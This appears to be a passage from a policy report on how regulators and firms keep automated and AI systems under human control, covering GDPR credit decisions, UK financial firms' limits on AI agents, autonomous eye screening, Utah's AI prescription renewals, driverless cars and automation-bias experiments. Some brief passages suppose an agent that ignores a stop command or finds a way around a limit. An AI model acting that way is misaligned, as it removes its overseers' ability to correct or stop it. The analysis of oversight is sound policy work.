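The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. For the woman who scored 600 on the interacting model, the lender could explain that with low card use she would have scored 645 and passed. Under the original scorecard, it would have to explain that average card use would have brought her only to 635. This explanation avoids the argument over how to divide the 30 points and is more useful to her than a ranked list. But there may be many such changes, and the lender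 still chooses which to mention.

### Attempts to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban on automated decisions and make them easier. National governments also had reservations, and their first compromise draft appears to have dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

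The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The European Parliament expects to settle its own in February (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026), and the two sides must then negotiate. Article 22 therefore still applies as the CJEU has interpreted it, and a lender planning to remove its human reviewers would be relying on a change that may not be adopted.

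The United Kingdom has already loosened its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaces the general restriction on significant automated decisions with one that mainly covers sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. For decisions based on other data, lenders no longer need to fit each automated refusal into a narrow exception, but they must inform people and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention.

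### What lenders have reason to buy

The duty to give reasons creates demand for models that lenders can inspect. Lenders can meet the duty with a scorecard, a machine-learning model whose designers limit interactions between variables, or a complex model paired with an explanation tool. The last option reduces the demand for inspectable models, especially in the United States, where the CFPB has withdrawn its warning and lenders choose among methods. The European standard is harder to meet with a loose approximation, because the explanation must cover what the company "actually applied".

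The duty to give reasons does not require a steerable model. A fully automated American lender could refuse 10,000 people a month, send each of them accurate reasons, and comply with Regulation B without any employee reading a file, even if the only way to redirect its model were to replace it. Article 14(4)(c) of the EU AI Act at least enables an overseer who can act on an output to interpret it, whereas the American notice goes to an applicant who has already been refused.

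The GDPR does provide for human review, though usually after the decision and on request. If 2% of those 10,000 people contested the decision and each review took 20 minutes, the lender would need about 67 hours of staff time a month, less than half a full-time job. The reviewer needs the authority to approve a loan the model rejected, and the lender can grant that authority without changing the model.

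Providers of language models have a stronger incentive to make their models' stated reasons accurate if they want the models to make credit decisions rather than just read payslips. They would have to show that the reasons a model gives are the ones that determined its decision, which requires suitable training as well as outside checks. Accurate reasons would also make the model easier to correct, because the person overseeing it would know what to change. However, most lenders can use a scorecard instead, so credit alone may not be a large enough market to fund this research.

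## What UK financial firms allow their AI agents to do

Supervisors in several countries want banks to keep AI agents under control. In a survey of UK financial firms, 80% of those that answered the detailed questions in 2026 had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had given agents broad autonomy. This could mean that regulated buyers want steerable AI, but it could also mean that firms don't yet trust agents with anything important, whatever the rules require.

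### Who answered the survey

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October, is its fourth survey on the subject with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, and 105 completed the full version, which included the detailed questions about agents.

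The survey has no meaningful response rate. Taking part was voluntary, and the regulators encouraged all firms to respond by 31 July, as Berchem (2026) explains in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*. The FCA regulates tens of thousands of firms, so the 105 that responded are a tiny, self-selected group. Firms with an AI team probably found the form easier to fill in, which would push up the 80%. Firms were also reporting to their own regulators, so one whose agent moved money without proper checks had good reason not to volunteer, which would push down the 2%. The Bank and the FCA present the results as evidence only about the firms that took part.

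### From advice to broad autonomy

The survey distinguished four degrees of freedom. The last column shows what each might mean in the IT department of a hypothetical insurer.

| What agents may do | Share of firms | Firms out of 105 | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support decisions | 80% | 84 | The agent diagnoses a failed server and suggests a repair |
| Act within predefined rules | 46% | About 48 | The agent restarts the server whenever a fixed list of conditions holds |
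| Act with conditional autonomy, needing approval for certain actions | 22% | About 23 | The agent repairs most faults but asks before changing the claims database |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% | About 2 | The agent looks for faults and repairs them, and engineers read the log |

The 2% is about two of the 105 firms. If these firms were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%, but they were self-selected, which makes the estimate less reliable.

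The 46% figure is more informative about what firms want. An agent that restarts servers under fixed rules may never ask anyone's permission. Many firms run several kinds of agent, so the groups overlap. Between 46% and 70% of firms let agents take at least some actions, and most of these firms control them partly by writing rules in advance. The survey's four categories don't show whether separate software enforces those rules or the firm relies on the model to follow them.

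DIGIT reports that coding agents and general productivity agents are the most common among UK financial firms. Only 16% of firms use agents for automated communication with customers, and 34% either do so or plan to within a year. No more than 9% use or plan to use them to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. An agent that releases loan money by itself, like the hypothetical bank's, would be rare in Britain.

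Large financial firms elsewhere set a similar limit. JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Financial Times. This is compatible with JPMorgan's plan for agents that work unattended, since an agent can rewrite old software overnight without the authority to trade.

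### Why the 2% in 2024 is a different number

In the previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 118 firms reported that 2% of their AI use cases had fully autonomous decision-making. This figure cannot be compared directly with the 2% in the 2026 survey, which is a share of firms rather than of use cases.

We can't tell from the two surveys whether autonomy has spread, because the 2024 result is a share of AI systems and is compatible with very different shares of firms. Suppose 100 firms have ten systems each, and 20 of the 1,000 systems (2%) are fully autonomous. The firms running those 20 systems could make up 2% of all firms, if two firms run ten each, or 20%, if 20 firms run one each.

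Large users widen the difference between counting systems and counting firms. In 2026, the ten firms with the most AI systems had 43% of all reported systems (Wraight 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). A count of systems mainly describes firms like these, while a count of firms gives a small credit broker the same weight as a global bank.

The surveys also covered different technology. The 2024 figure includes every kind of AI, even models that only flag suspicious card payments, while the 2026 figure includes only agents. In 2024, 55% of use cases already involved some automated decision-making. About a quarter of those were semi-autonomous, meaning the system made a range of decisions itself but left critical or ambiguous ones to people. UK firms were therefore used to letting software make some decisions, at least in narrow tasks.

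### Why another survey found 93%

A June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes safe use of cloud computing, seems to contradict the UK result. According to CIO Dive, the report found that 62% of financial services firms had deployed AI agents and 93% of those firms gave the agents autonomy.

The figures are mostly consistent if "autonomy" means being able to take at least some actions without asking. Multiplying 62% by 93% gives about 58% of all firms, which is within the UK survey's range of 46% to 70% for firms whose agents can do more than advise. The UK's 2% refers only to the most autonomous agents, so a firm could easily be in the 93% but not the 2%.

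The surveys also disagree about how many firms have agents at all. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF), surveyed financial institutions around the world. *An eye on AI in financial services*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, reports that over half were experimenting with agents but only about 21% had got beyond the pilot stage, which is far below 80%.

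Timing may explain part of the gap, because the Cambridge report appeared in April and the UK survey stayed open until the end of July. Firms that volunteer for a long questionnaire may also be keener on AI than most. And people use the word "agent" loosely, so a firm that gave its staff an office assistant that can search files might report a deployed agent in one survey and not in another.

Burges Salmon thinks the 21% in the Cambridge survey are mostly fintechs using products built for finance. These products contain enough regulatory rules and risk limits for firms to trust them with "higher autonomy in well-defined, repeatable tasks". Firms therefore seem to allow more autonomy when someone has already limited what the agent can do.

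### Buyers who cannot see inside the product

Demand for steerable AI also depends on whether firms can get it from their suppliers. Wraight reports that third parties supplied 53% of the systems that UK firms rated as highly material, up from 35% in 2024. A system's materiality depends on how much it matters to the business, including how many customers it affects. Only about 7% of AI systems had this rating, so the highly material systems from third parties make up less than 4% of all systems, but their failure would be among the most harmful.

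Firms know much less about third-party AI systems than about their own. Of the respondents, 77% reported deep knowledge of AI they had developed internally, but only 24% did for third-party systems. Most (81%) relied on vendors' assurances and contracts, and 54% had difficulty applying model-risk principles to vendors' models.

This ignorance weakens a buyer's bargaining position. Suppose two vendors offer the insurer a claims agent, and both promise that it will always obey a stop command. One has spent heavily on training and testing its model to do so, and charges 20% more. If the insurer can't test the difference, it has little reason to pay more, and the careful vendor loses the sale. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the used-car trade, where buyers who can't recognise a good car won't pay for one. A contract alone doesn't solve the problem, because the insurer can claim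 damages for an ignored command only if it notices the failure and can prove it.

Many firms might not notice problems with their AI systems. According to DIGIT, 94% of those that completed the full questionnaire had firm-wide AI policies, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and a similar share reported periodic reviews of their systems.

Supplier concentration further weakens buyers' bargaining power. The three largest suppliers account for 79% of reported relationships for the cloud and computing services on which AI runs. For the models themselves, the Bank of England found in 2024 that the top three providers made up 44% of those named, up from 18% in 2022. A mid-sized insurer is a minor customer to any of these companies. It might persuade a specialist vendor to add an approval screen, but it is unlikely to persuade an AI lab to retrain a model that millions of other people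 use.

Firms could do better by acting together or having regulators act for them. The Treasury has designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties, which puts their services to the financial sector under direct oversight. But this regime concerns resilience, and a resilient cloud service can still host an agent that ignores its instructions.

Another proposal would deal more directly with the model itself. RegAlert's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026) reports that the Bank of England recommended minimum standards for third-party AI providers after meeting with firms in late 2025. If a standard included tests of how models respond to correction, small buyers could compare products they can't examine themselves. Until a standard like this exists, the insurer will probably rely on external controls.

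### Model risk and personal accountability

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, set out five model-risk principles for banks in supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. The principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce risk when a model performs poorly.

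Much of this resembles SR 11-7, the older American guidance, but SS1/23 defines a model more broadly. Its definition allows qualitative output, so a language model that writes a credit assessment fits it more easily. The UK has also kept AI within its model-risk framework, whereas the American agencies excluded agents from theirs in April. According to RegAlert (2026), the Bank and the PRA told the government that month that they would build on the existing principles, which apply to any technology.

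SS1/23 applies only to banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Insurers, brokers and most asset managers fall outside it. Because many of the 105 firms are outside its scope, it can't be the direct reason so few of them allow broad autonomy.

The Senior Managers Regime, which applies more widely, requires a firm to assign responsibility for each important part of its business to a named person, whom the regulator approves. If that part of the business breaks the rules, regulators can fine or ban a manager who did not take "reasonable steps" to prevent it.

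Suppose an insurer's AI agent wrongly rejects 1,200 claims. If the agent only made recommendations, the director responsible for claims can show the regulator the staff's reviews of them. If it acted under fixed rules, the director can show the rules, tests and alerts. If it chose its own methods, the director has to explain why it was reasonable to allow that. A vendor's promise that the model is well trained would probably not be enough. The regime therefore gives managers more reason to buy controls they can show a regulator than to buy a model whose good behaviour they have to take on trust.

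According to *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study for the FCA's board of how AI might change consumer finance, the regime comes under more strain as AI becomes more autonomous. The review uses the five levels of autonomy that Feng and colleagues devised, and finds that the regime works well while a person operates, collaborates with or advises the AI. Oversight becomes harder when the person only approves the AI's actions. When the person only observes, "meaningful human control" is difficult to prove, although the named manager is still accountable.

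The 46% of firms with rule-following agents are hard to place on this scale. When an agent restarts a server, for example, nobody approves that particular restart, so the engineers are in a sense observers. But the rules leave the agent so little choice that whoever wrote them has effectively made the decision. It is harder to tell who is accountable when the rules only set boundaries and the agent decides what to do within them.

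Firms wanted guidance on which steps count as reasonable when an AI system acts by itself, and Mills recommended that the FCA clarify this. No firm asked Mills to change the accountability model. Mills also warned that saying a person is "in the loop" won't be enough. The firm has to specify what that person does, what information they receive and when they can intervene.

Mills separately recommends that the FCA's AI Lab work with developers and firms before new models are in wide use, so that regulators' concerns can influence design. Mills doesn't want the lab to certify models, so developers could hear those concerns without acting on them.

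The FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (FCA, 2026) in November. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the FCA wants agents to have clear limits. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that it is most concerned about agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. Firms were already keeping almost the same activities from agents in July, so they did not need the FCA's advice to be careful.

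The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee also warned in November that AI agents at different firms could amplify market swings by responding to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Steerability within each firm can't fix this problem. If forty asset managers' agents all follow their instructions to sell when prices fall 5%, they may together cause a crash.

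### Whether regulation causes the caution

A good test would compare regulated firms with similar unregulated ones doing the same work, or the same firms before and after a rule change. The UK survey can't be used for the first comparison because it covers only regulated firms, or for the second because its questions about agents have no earlier equivalent.

The best evidence that regulation matters comes from the Bank of England's meetings with firms. RegAlert reports that cautious risk departments and traditional validation methods were slowing AI deployment. This is plausible given how quickly the technology changes. Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models between late 2025 and July 2026.

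Personal accountability could add to the delay. If an agent saves the insurer £3 million a year, most of the benefit goes to shareholders, but if it fails badly, the responsible director's career could end. The director might therefore refuse an agent that would be worth the risk to the company. Mills found that clearer guidance could make firms more confident about delegating to AI, which suggests that legal uncertainty is holding some of them back.

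However, firms have an interest in telling regulators that regulation is the obstacle, and risk departments may be slow for good reasons. When the Bank of England asked firms in 2024 what constrained their use of AI, the biggest regulatory constraint was data protection, followed by rules on resilience, cybersecurity and third parties, and by the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Model-risk rules and senior managers' accountability were not among the leading answers. The biggest constraint outside regulation was the safety, security and robustness of the models, followed by a shortage of skilled staff. In 2026, 40% of firms named information security and operational resilience as a major constraint on buying AI from third parties, and 34% named lack of transparency.

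These answers fit poorly with the idea that firms would immediately hand decisions to agents if the rules allowed it. But they don't clearly separate the explanations, because a firm may care about security both for its own sake and because a regulator will ask about it.

Fear of losses explains the caution about trading and payments at least as well as regulation does, since a bad trade loses money within seconds whether or not anyone has broken a rule. Bank model-risk rules do not cover the hedge funds that Citadel and Bridgewater run, yet both firms also keep AI from deciding trades.

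But fear of losses can't be the whole explanation either. Financial firms have let conventional algorithms place orders without individual approval for decades, and those can lose money just as fast. Unlike those algorithms, an agent built on a language model may respond to the same situation in different ways, and nobody can list in advance everything it might do. Agents were also still unreliable in early 2026. Mills cites METR's finding that the best agents could complete software tasks that take a person 12 hours, but only about half the time. Even an agent that is right 99% of the time would get 50 of 5,000 insurance claims wrong.

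In some cases, firms probably require human approval because removing it would save little, as when a person needs only a minute to approve a large trade that an agent has prepared. Customers' reluctance may also hold firms back, since Mills found that only one in five UK adults was open to AI making financial decisions for them. Neither explanation accounts well for limits on agents that do thousands of small tasks out of customers' sight, where autonomy would save the most.

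Regulation probably explains some of firms' caution about decisions that affect customers, where a named manager has to justify what happened. Even without regulation, firms would likely be nearly as careful about trades and payments. The regulators run the survey every two years, according to JD Supra's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services* (2026), so the next one is due in 2028. If only 2% of firms still allow broad autonomy then, even though agents have become more reliable and the rules are much the same, the case that regulation is the main cause of this caution will be much stronger.

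## Autonomous systems that regulators have approved: medicine and driverless cars

Few UK financial firms give AI agents broad autonomy, but regulators in other sectors have approved systems that act on their own. American authorities have licensed driverless taxis and software that screens for an eye disease without a specialist. Utah is testing an AI system that renews prescriptions. Doctors are due to check every decision at first and only a sample later.

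### An eye test without an eye doctor

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can blind patients who go untreated. In April 2018 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, authorised IDx-DR, software that looks for the disease in photographs of the eye without needing a clinician to interpret them. Staff at an ordinary clinic take the photographs, and the software returns one of two results within minutes, according to MobiHealthNews' *FDA permits marketing of AI software that autonomously detects diabetic retinopathy*. Either the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist, or the test is negative and the patient should repeat it in 12 months.

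The FDA based its decision on *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at primary care clinics. Certified photographers also took more detailed images of the participants' eyes, which a specialist reading centre graded for comparison. The software correctly identified 87.2% of people with the disease (its sensitivity) and 90.7% of people without it (its specificity). Both results beat the targets set before the trial, 85% and 82.5%. However, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity starts at 81.8%, so the true figure could be a little under the target.

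About 24% of the participants had the disease. Among 1,000 similar patients, the software would correctly refer about 208, miss 30, and send 71 healthy people to a specialist unnecessarily. The FDA accepted a known error rate instead of requiring a person to look for each error. That is easier to defend when the alternative is often no test. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* notes that many patients are not screened, partly because there are too few eye specialists.

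Payment came later than approval. Autonomous retinal analysis gained an American billing code in 2021, and Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, set a national price for it the following year. Use was still low in mid-2023. Kevin Wu and colleagues, writing in the journal NEJM AI, found only about 15,000 insurance claims by then, in a country with some 38 million diabetics. The maker now reports use in more than 1,000 clinics, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. It also accepts liability by contract in place of the clinicians, which gives clinics more reason to buy a system that works alone.

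Other companies have followed. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) tested a rival system, AEYE-DS, in three trials with over 1,200 patients. Several of these researchers work for the company that makes it. A correct referral can save a patient's sight only if the patient goes to the appointment, but *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia* points out that most studies of AI screening measure diagnostic accuracy and not what happens to patients afterwards.

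### Updates agreed in advance

The FDA authorises a particular version of a device, so the maker may need another clearance after a significant change. In 2021, IDx-DR's maker sought clearance for an updated interface for the staff who take the photographs. According to Innolitics, which republishes FDA device records, the company submitted a usability study with untrained operators and cited the original trial for the rest of its evidence.

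In December 2022 Congress gave manufacturers another route, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will carry out and test each one, and assesses the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, but it still needs one for anything outside the plan.

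Suppose a plan lets an eye-screening company retrain its software for a second camera if sensitivity stays above 87% and specificity above 90% on 2,000 new images. The retrained version has 93% sensitivity and 86% specificity. It catches more disease, but the company can't release it under the plan because its specificity is too low, which means it would also send more people without the disease to specialists. The company also couldn't use the plan to start diagnosing glaucoma.

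The EU AI Act similarly doesn't count a change as a "substantial modification" if the provider fixed it in advance and the initial assessment covered it. A system that keeps learning can therefore stay on the market if its maker can say beforehand how it will change. This wouldn't help with an agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody predicted. The Act's high-risk duties for AI in medical devices also start only in August 2028. Both arrangements favour developers who can change one part of a model's behaviour without disturbing the rest.

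### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah began letting Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 medicines. The patient proves their identity, photographs the old label, and answers questions about side effects and other medicines. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) bars the system from starting or changing a treatment and from renewing controlled drugs. It also requires the system to pass complicated cases to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor too.

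The agreement sets out three phases of human review. Doctors check renewals for the first 250 patients before they go to the pharmacy, and for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. After that, they check 5–10% of renewals each month. Medical Economics (2026) reports that the first threshold applies separately to each class of medicine. Deseret News (2026) counts nine classes, which would mean 2,250 reviews in the first phase. The second phase is less certain, since Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes it as a check of only 10% of cases.

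The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement after the state had made it, and in April asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused because doctors were still approving every renewal and the state could cancel the pilot if it proved unsafe (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The American College of Physicians objects to any system that renews prescriptions without a doctor reviewing the renewal at the time. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to AP's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

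Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports the latest results, which run to the end of September, using data that journalists obtained from the state. The AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests. If only completed renewals count towards the 250, Doctronic can have finished the first phase in at most two of the nine classes. Both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI on safety grounds in 13 of the reviewed renewals. If the AI completed all 13, they make up at least 2% of its completed renewals.

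Doctronic reports no adverse events and 97% agreement with doctors, but the 97% is generous because it includes renewals that a second doctor accepted after the first had asked for more information. The first doctor to look at a recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time in the first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare. Doctronic's deal with Utah uses agreement with doctors as a benchmark but sets no pass mark. The Utah Department of Commerce set a stricter test for the state's next pilot, in which Legion Health renews psychiatric medicines. It requires more than 98% agreement over the first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000. Doctronic's 97% would fail at the first stage, unless the two companies calculate agreement differently.

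Reviews with a strict pass mark can still miss rare harms. If one renewal in 2,000 would seriously injure the patient, there is an 88% chance that 250 reviews would include no such case, and a more than 50% chance that 1,250 reviews would include none.

The reviewers can also judge only what they see. Nonalgorithmic cites an article in JAMA Internal Medicine that found no public evidence that the system can read laboratory results, although some of the medicines require blood tests. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," the article says. Doctronic had argued in its original proposal to the state that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any clinical contact with the patient. This is a fair point, because a hurried renewal by a busy doctor is a more realistic comparison than a careful appointment, though the doctor may have the patient's records.

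Doctronic has a strong financial reason to leave the first phase. It charges $4 for a renewal. If a doctor costs $150 an hour and spends three minutes on each review, checking every case costs $7.50 per renewal, while checking 5–10% costs 38 to 75 cents. The AI declined to recommend renewal in 28% of cases, and doctors thought 31% of those decisions were too cautious. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. The ability to make such adjustments is a form of steerability, but Doctronic earns more when the system approves more renewals.

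Responsibility is less clear than with the eye test. Utah has agreed not to discipline a doctor merely for being named as the prescriber on a prescription renewed by AI. Patients keep their legal remedies against Doctronic, which has malpractice insurance. But according to Nonalgorithmic, Doctronic's terms of service cap damages and require individual arbitration.

Utah had expanded the experiment to four such pilots by October, and two large health systems had signed on, according to Bruce's *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026). The AI in one pilot can issue first-time prescriptions for acne, but doctors must still review every case, WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports. Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, considers most of the medicines on Doctronic's list low-risk but warns of scope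 creep.

### From a safety driver to an empty seat

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits for driverless cars in stages. A company first gets a permit to test its cars with a trained person at the wheel who can take over. To get a permit to test without a person at the wheel, it must specify the roads and conditions in which the car can drive itself, keep a communications link to remote staff, and give the police a plan for dealing with the car. A third permit allows public use. A separate agency, the Public Utilities Commission, decides whether the company may charge passengers.

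Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, and Cruise, owned by General Motors, won permission for paid driverless rides throughout San Francisco in August 2023. That October another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Within weeks California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, accusing the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

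From July 2026, a 2024 California law, AB 1777, will let officials order a company to keep its driverless cars out of an area during an emergency, such as the streets around a fire. The company must pass the order to its fleet within two minutes. Nobody has to approve each turn the cars make, but the cars must be steerable enough for the company to redirect them.

### Who answers for the car in Britain

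The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 addresses more directly who is responsible for how a car drives. In an ordinary car, the driver is responsible even with driver-assistance features on. For each car authorised as self-driving, a company called the authorised self-driving entity is responsible. The government can authorise a car this way if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The safety principles behind that test must aim for at least the standard of "careful and competent human drivers".

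Suppose a woman is reading in her authorised car when it runs a red light. She is the "user-in-charge", the person who may have to take over, but she can't be prosecuted because the car was driving itself. Regulators can fine the company, order it to fix the fault, or suspend its authorisation. If the car had asked her to take over, with enough warning, and she had kept reading, she would lose that protection once the warning period ended. She remains responsible for things like insurance and seat belts. A taxi with no user-in-charge on board needs a licensed operator to oversee its journeys. The government has been aiming to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

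British finance assigns blame differently. The insurance director in the earlier example remains personally accountable for what an agent does with claims, and so has reason to want people to approve its decisions. The woman in the car has no such reason, and the company responsible for the car, which has to prevent crashes, will keep a human in control only if that makes the car safer.

### What the crash figures can show

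*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study led by Waymo researchers, covers 56.7 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel. Its baseline is the human crash rate in the areas where Waymo operates, calculated from police reports and state mileage data. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections.

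An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, supports the general result. It found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, according to Streetsblog USA (2026). The overall crash rate was 76% lower than for human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Some of that gap may come from differences in which crashes get reported to the police.

These comparisons are weak evidence about deaths. The American road death rate is roughly 1.26 per 100 million miles, so average drivers would cause fewer than one death over the distance in Waymo's study. A fleet would have to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower. The average also includes people who are drunk, exhausted or texting, so a car could be much safer than the average driver and still fall short of the careful and competent driver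 in the British Act, although reductions of 80% or more make that less likely.

People still help the cars from a distance. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, an earlier Waymo study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, describes a service with no human driver "either in the vehicle or remotely". Remote staff answer questions, such as whether a lane is closed, and the car's software determines how to use the answer. This makes sense for a moving vehicle, since a video link can lag or fail, but it means the crash figures are for cars that occasionally receive human advice.

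The arrangement failed in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out the traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some sent requests for confirmation to remote staff. This human check works for one car at a time, but so many requests arrived at once that the replies came late, and stationary cars created a hazard by blocking the streets. Waymo paused the service and later began changing the software to give its cars more autonomy, so that they would need less confirmation.

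### The price of removing the approver

Regulators have used much the same method in all of these cases, though not equally well.

| Element | Eye screening | Utah renewals | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded task | One disease, two possible results | Existing prescriptions on a fixed list | Specified roads and conditions |
| Performance standard | Accuracy targets set before the trial | Agreement with doctors, without a pass mark | In Britain, a careful and competent driver |
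| Staged release | A trial before sale | Review before issue, then after it, then by sample | Safety driver, empty car, paying passengers |
| Reporting | Serious injuries and malfunctions | Monthly reports and complaints | Crashes |
| Who answers for errors | The maker, by contract | The company, within limits it wrote itself | In Britain, the authorised company |

A bank could borrow the method for its loan agent. It might confine the agent to renewing existing credit lines and have officers check the first 250 releases beforehand, the next 1,000 afterwards, and only a sample after that. But no American bank supervisor licenses agents or has set a pass mark, so each bank would have to decide when the evidence was good enough and defend that decision if the agent later failed.

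These approvals can be read as showing that demand for human control fades as evidence of safety builds up. The safety driver leaves the car, and Utah's doctors go from checking every case to checking one in ten or twenty. There is also a financial reason to remove people, because a $4 renewal can't cover a doctor's time and a self-driving taxi with a paid driver costs more to run than an ordinary taxi. If steerability meant having a person approve each action, regulated markets would stop paying for it once a system had a good record.

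These regulators have allowed systems to act without approval of each action, but have kept the power to limit, correct or stop them. Control now applies to the fleet and the software version rather than to each decision. The DMV took Cruise's driverless fleet off the road by suspending its permits. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars after some had driven past stopped school buses. In medicine, a change control plan limits how a device may be modified.

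Most of these controls act on the company, which helps people who want AI to stay under human direction more than developers who hope to sell a more obedient model. The eye-screening software cannot prevent a recall, and Utah can end Doctronic's renewals whatever the model does. Cars are a partial exception because they must clear an area when told to and stop somewhere safe. A general-purpose agent would be another because it might find a way around a limit, but regulators have so far given full autonomy only to systems with very few ways to do so.

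Whether a fleet can be stopped also depends on who wants to stop it. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads while school buses were running, and Waymo kept operating. A system also becomes harder to stop as people come to rely on it. Utah can cancel Doctronic's agreement at any time and for any reason. Doing so would disrupt few patients while the AI has completed fewer than 600 renewals, but it would disrupt far more if half a million patients had stopped seeing a doctor for theirs.

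## Experiments on whether human overseers catch errors

Many rules on AI in banks and workplaces still rely on a person to notice the AI's errors, although regulators have let eye-screening software and driverless taxis operate without a reviewer. These rules create little demand for steerable AI if a reviewer's signature satisfies them. In experiments, reviewers often catch about half of the AI's errors or fewer, and many feel confident in the wrong answers they accept.

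### Hiring and lending

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest tests, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to repay. They then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" models used neither attribute.

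Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third had no AI advice, a third had advice from a fair model, and a third had advice from a generic one. The researchers told them which kind they had and warned that relying on the generic model could lead them to discriminate. They paid the professionals according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

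Without AI, the professionals favoured women. This bias disappeared with the fair AI and became a bias against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians. The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one.

The professionals often overrode the AI, though. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. But the professionals overrode it partly to suit their own preferences, and the AI's discrimination still affected their choices.

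The professionals knew about the bias, so the experiment mainly tested whether they would correct it, not whether they would notice it. Most would have earned more by following the AI every time. In later interviews, participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Bank loan officers may well do the same, and making them more aware of automation bias would not change that.

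HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington study in which 528 Americans screened applicants for 16 kinds of job with simulated AI recommendations. Their choices mirrored the recommendations' racial bias, even when it was moderate.

### Reading scans with a misleading AI

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with the help of a supposed AI system. The system suggested a category for each mammogram on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. Its first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

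| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

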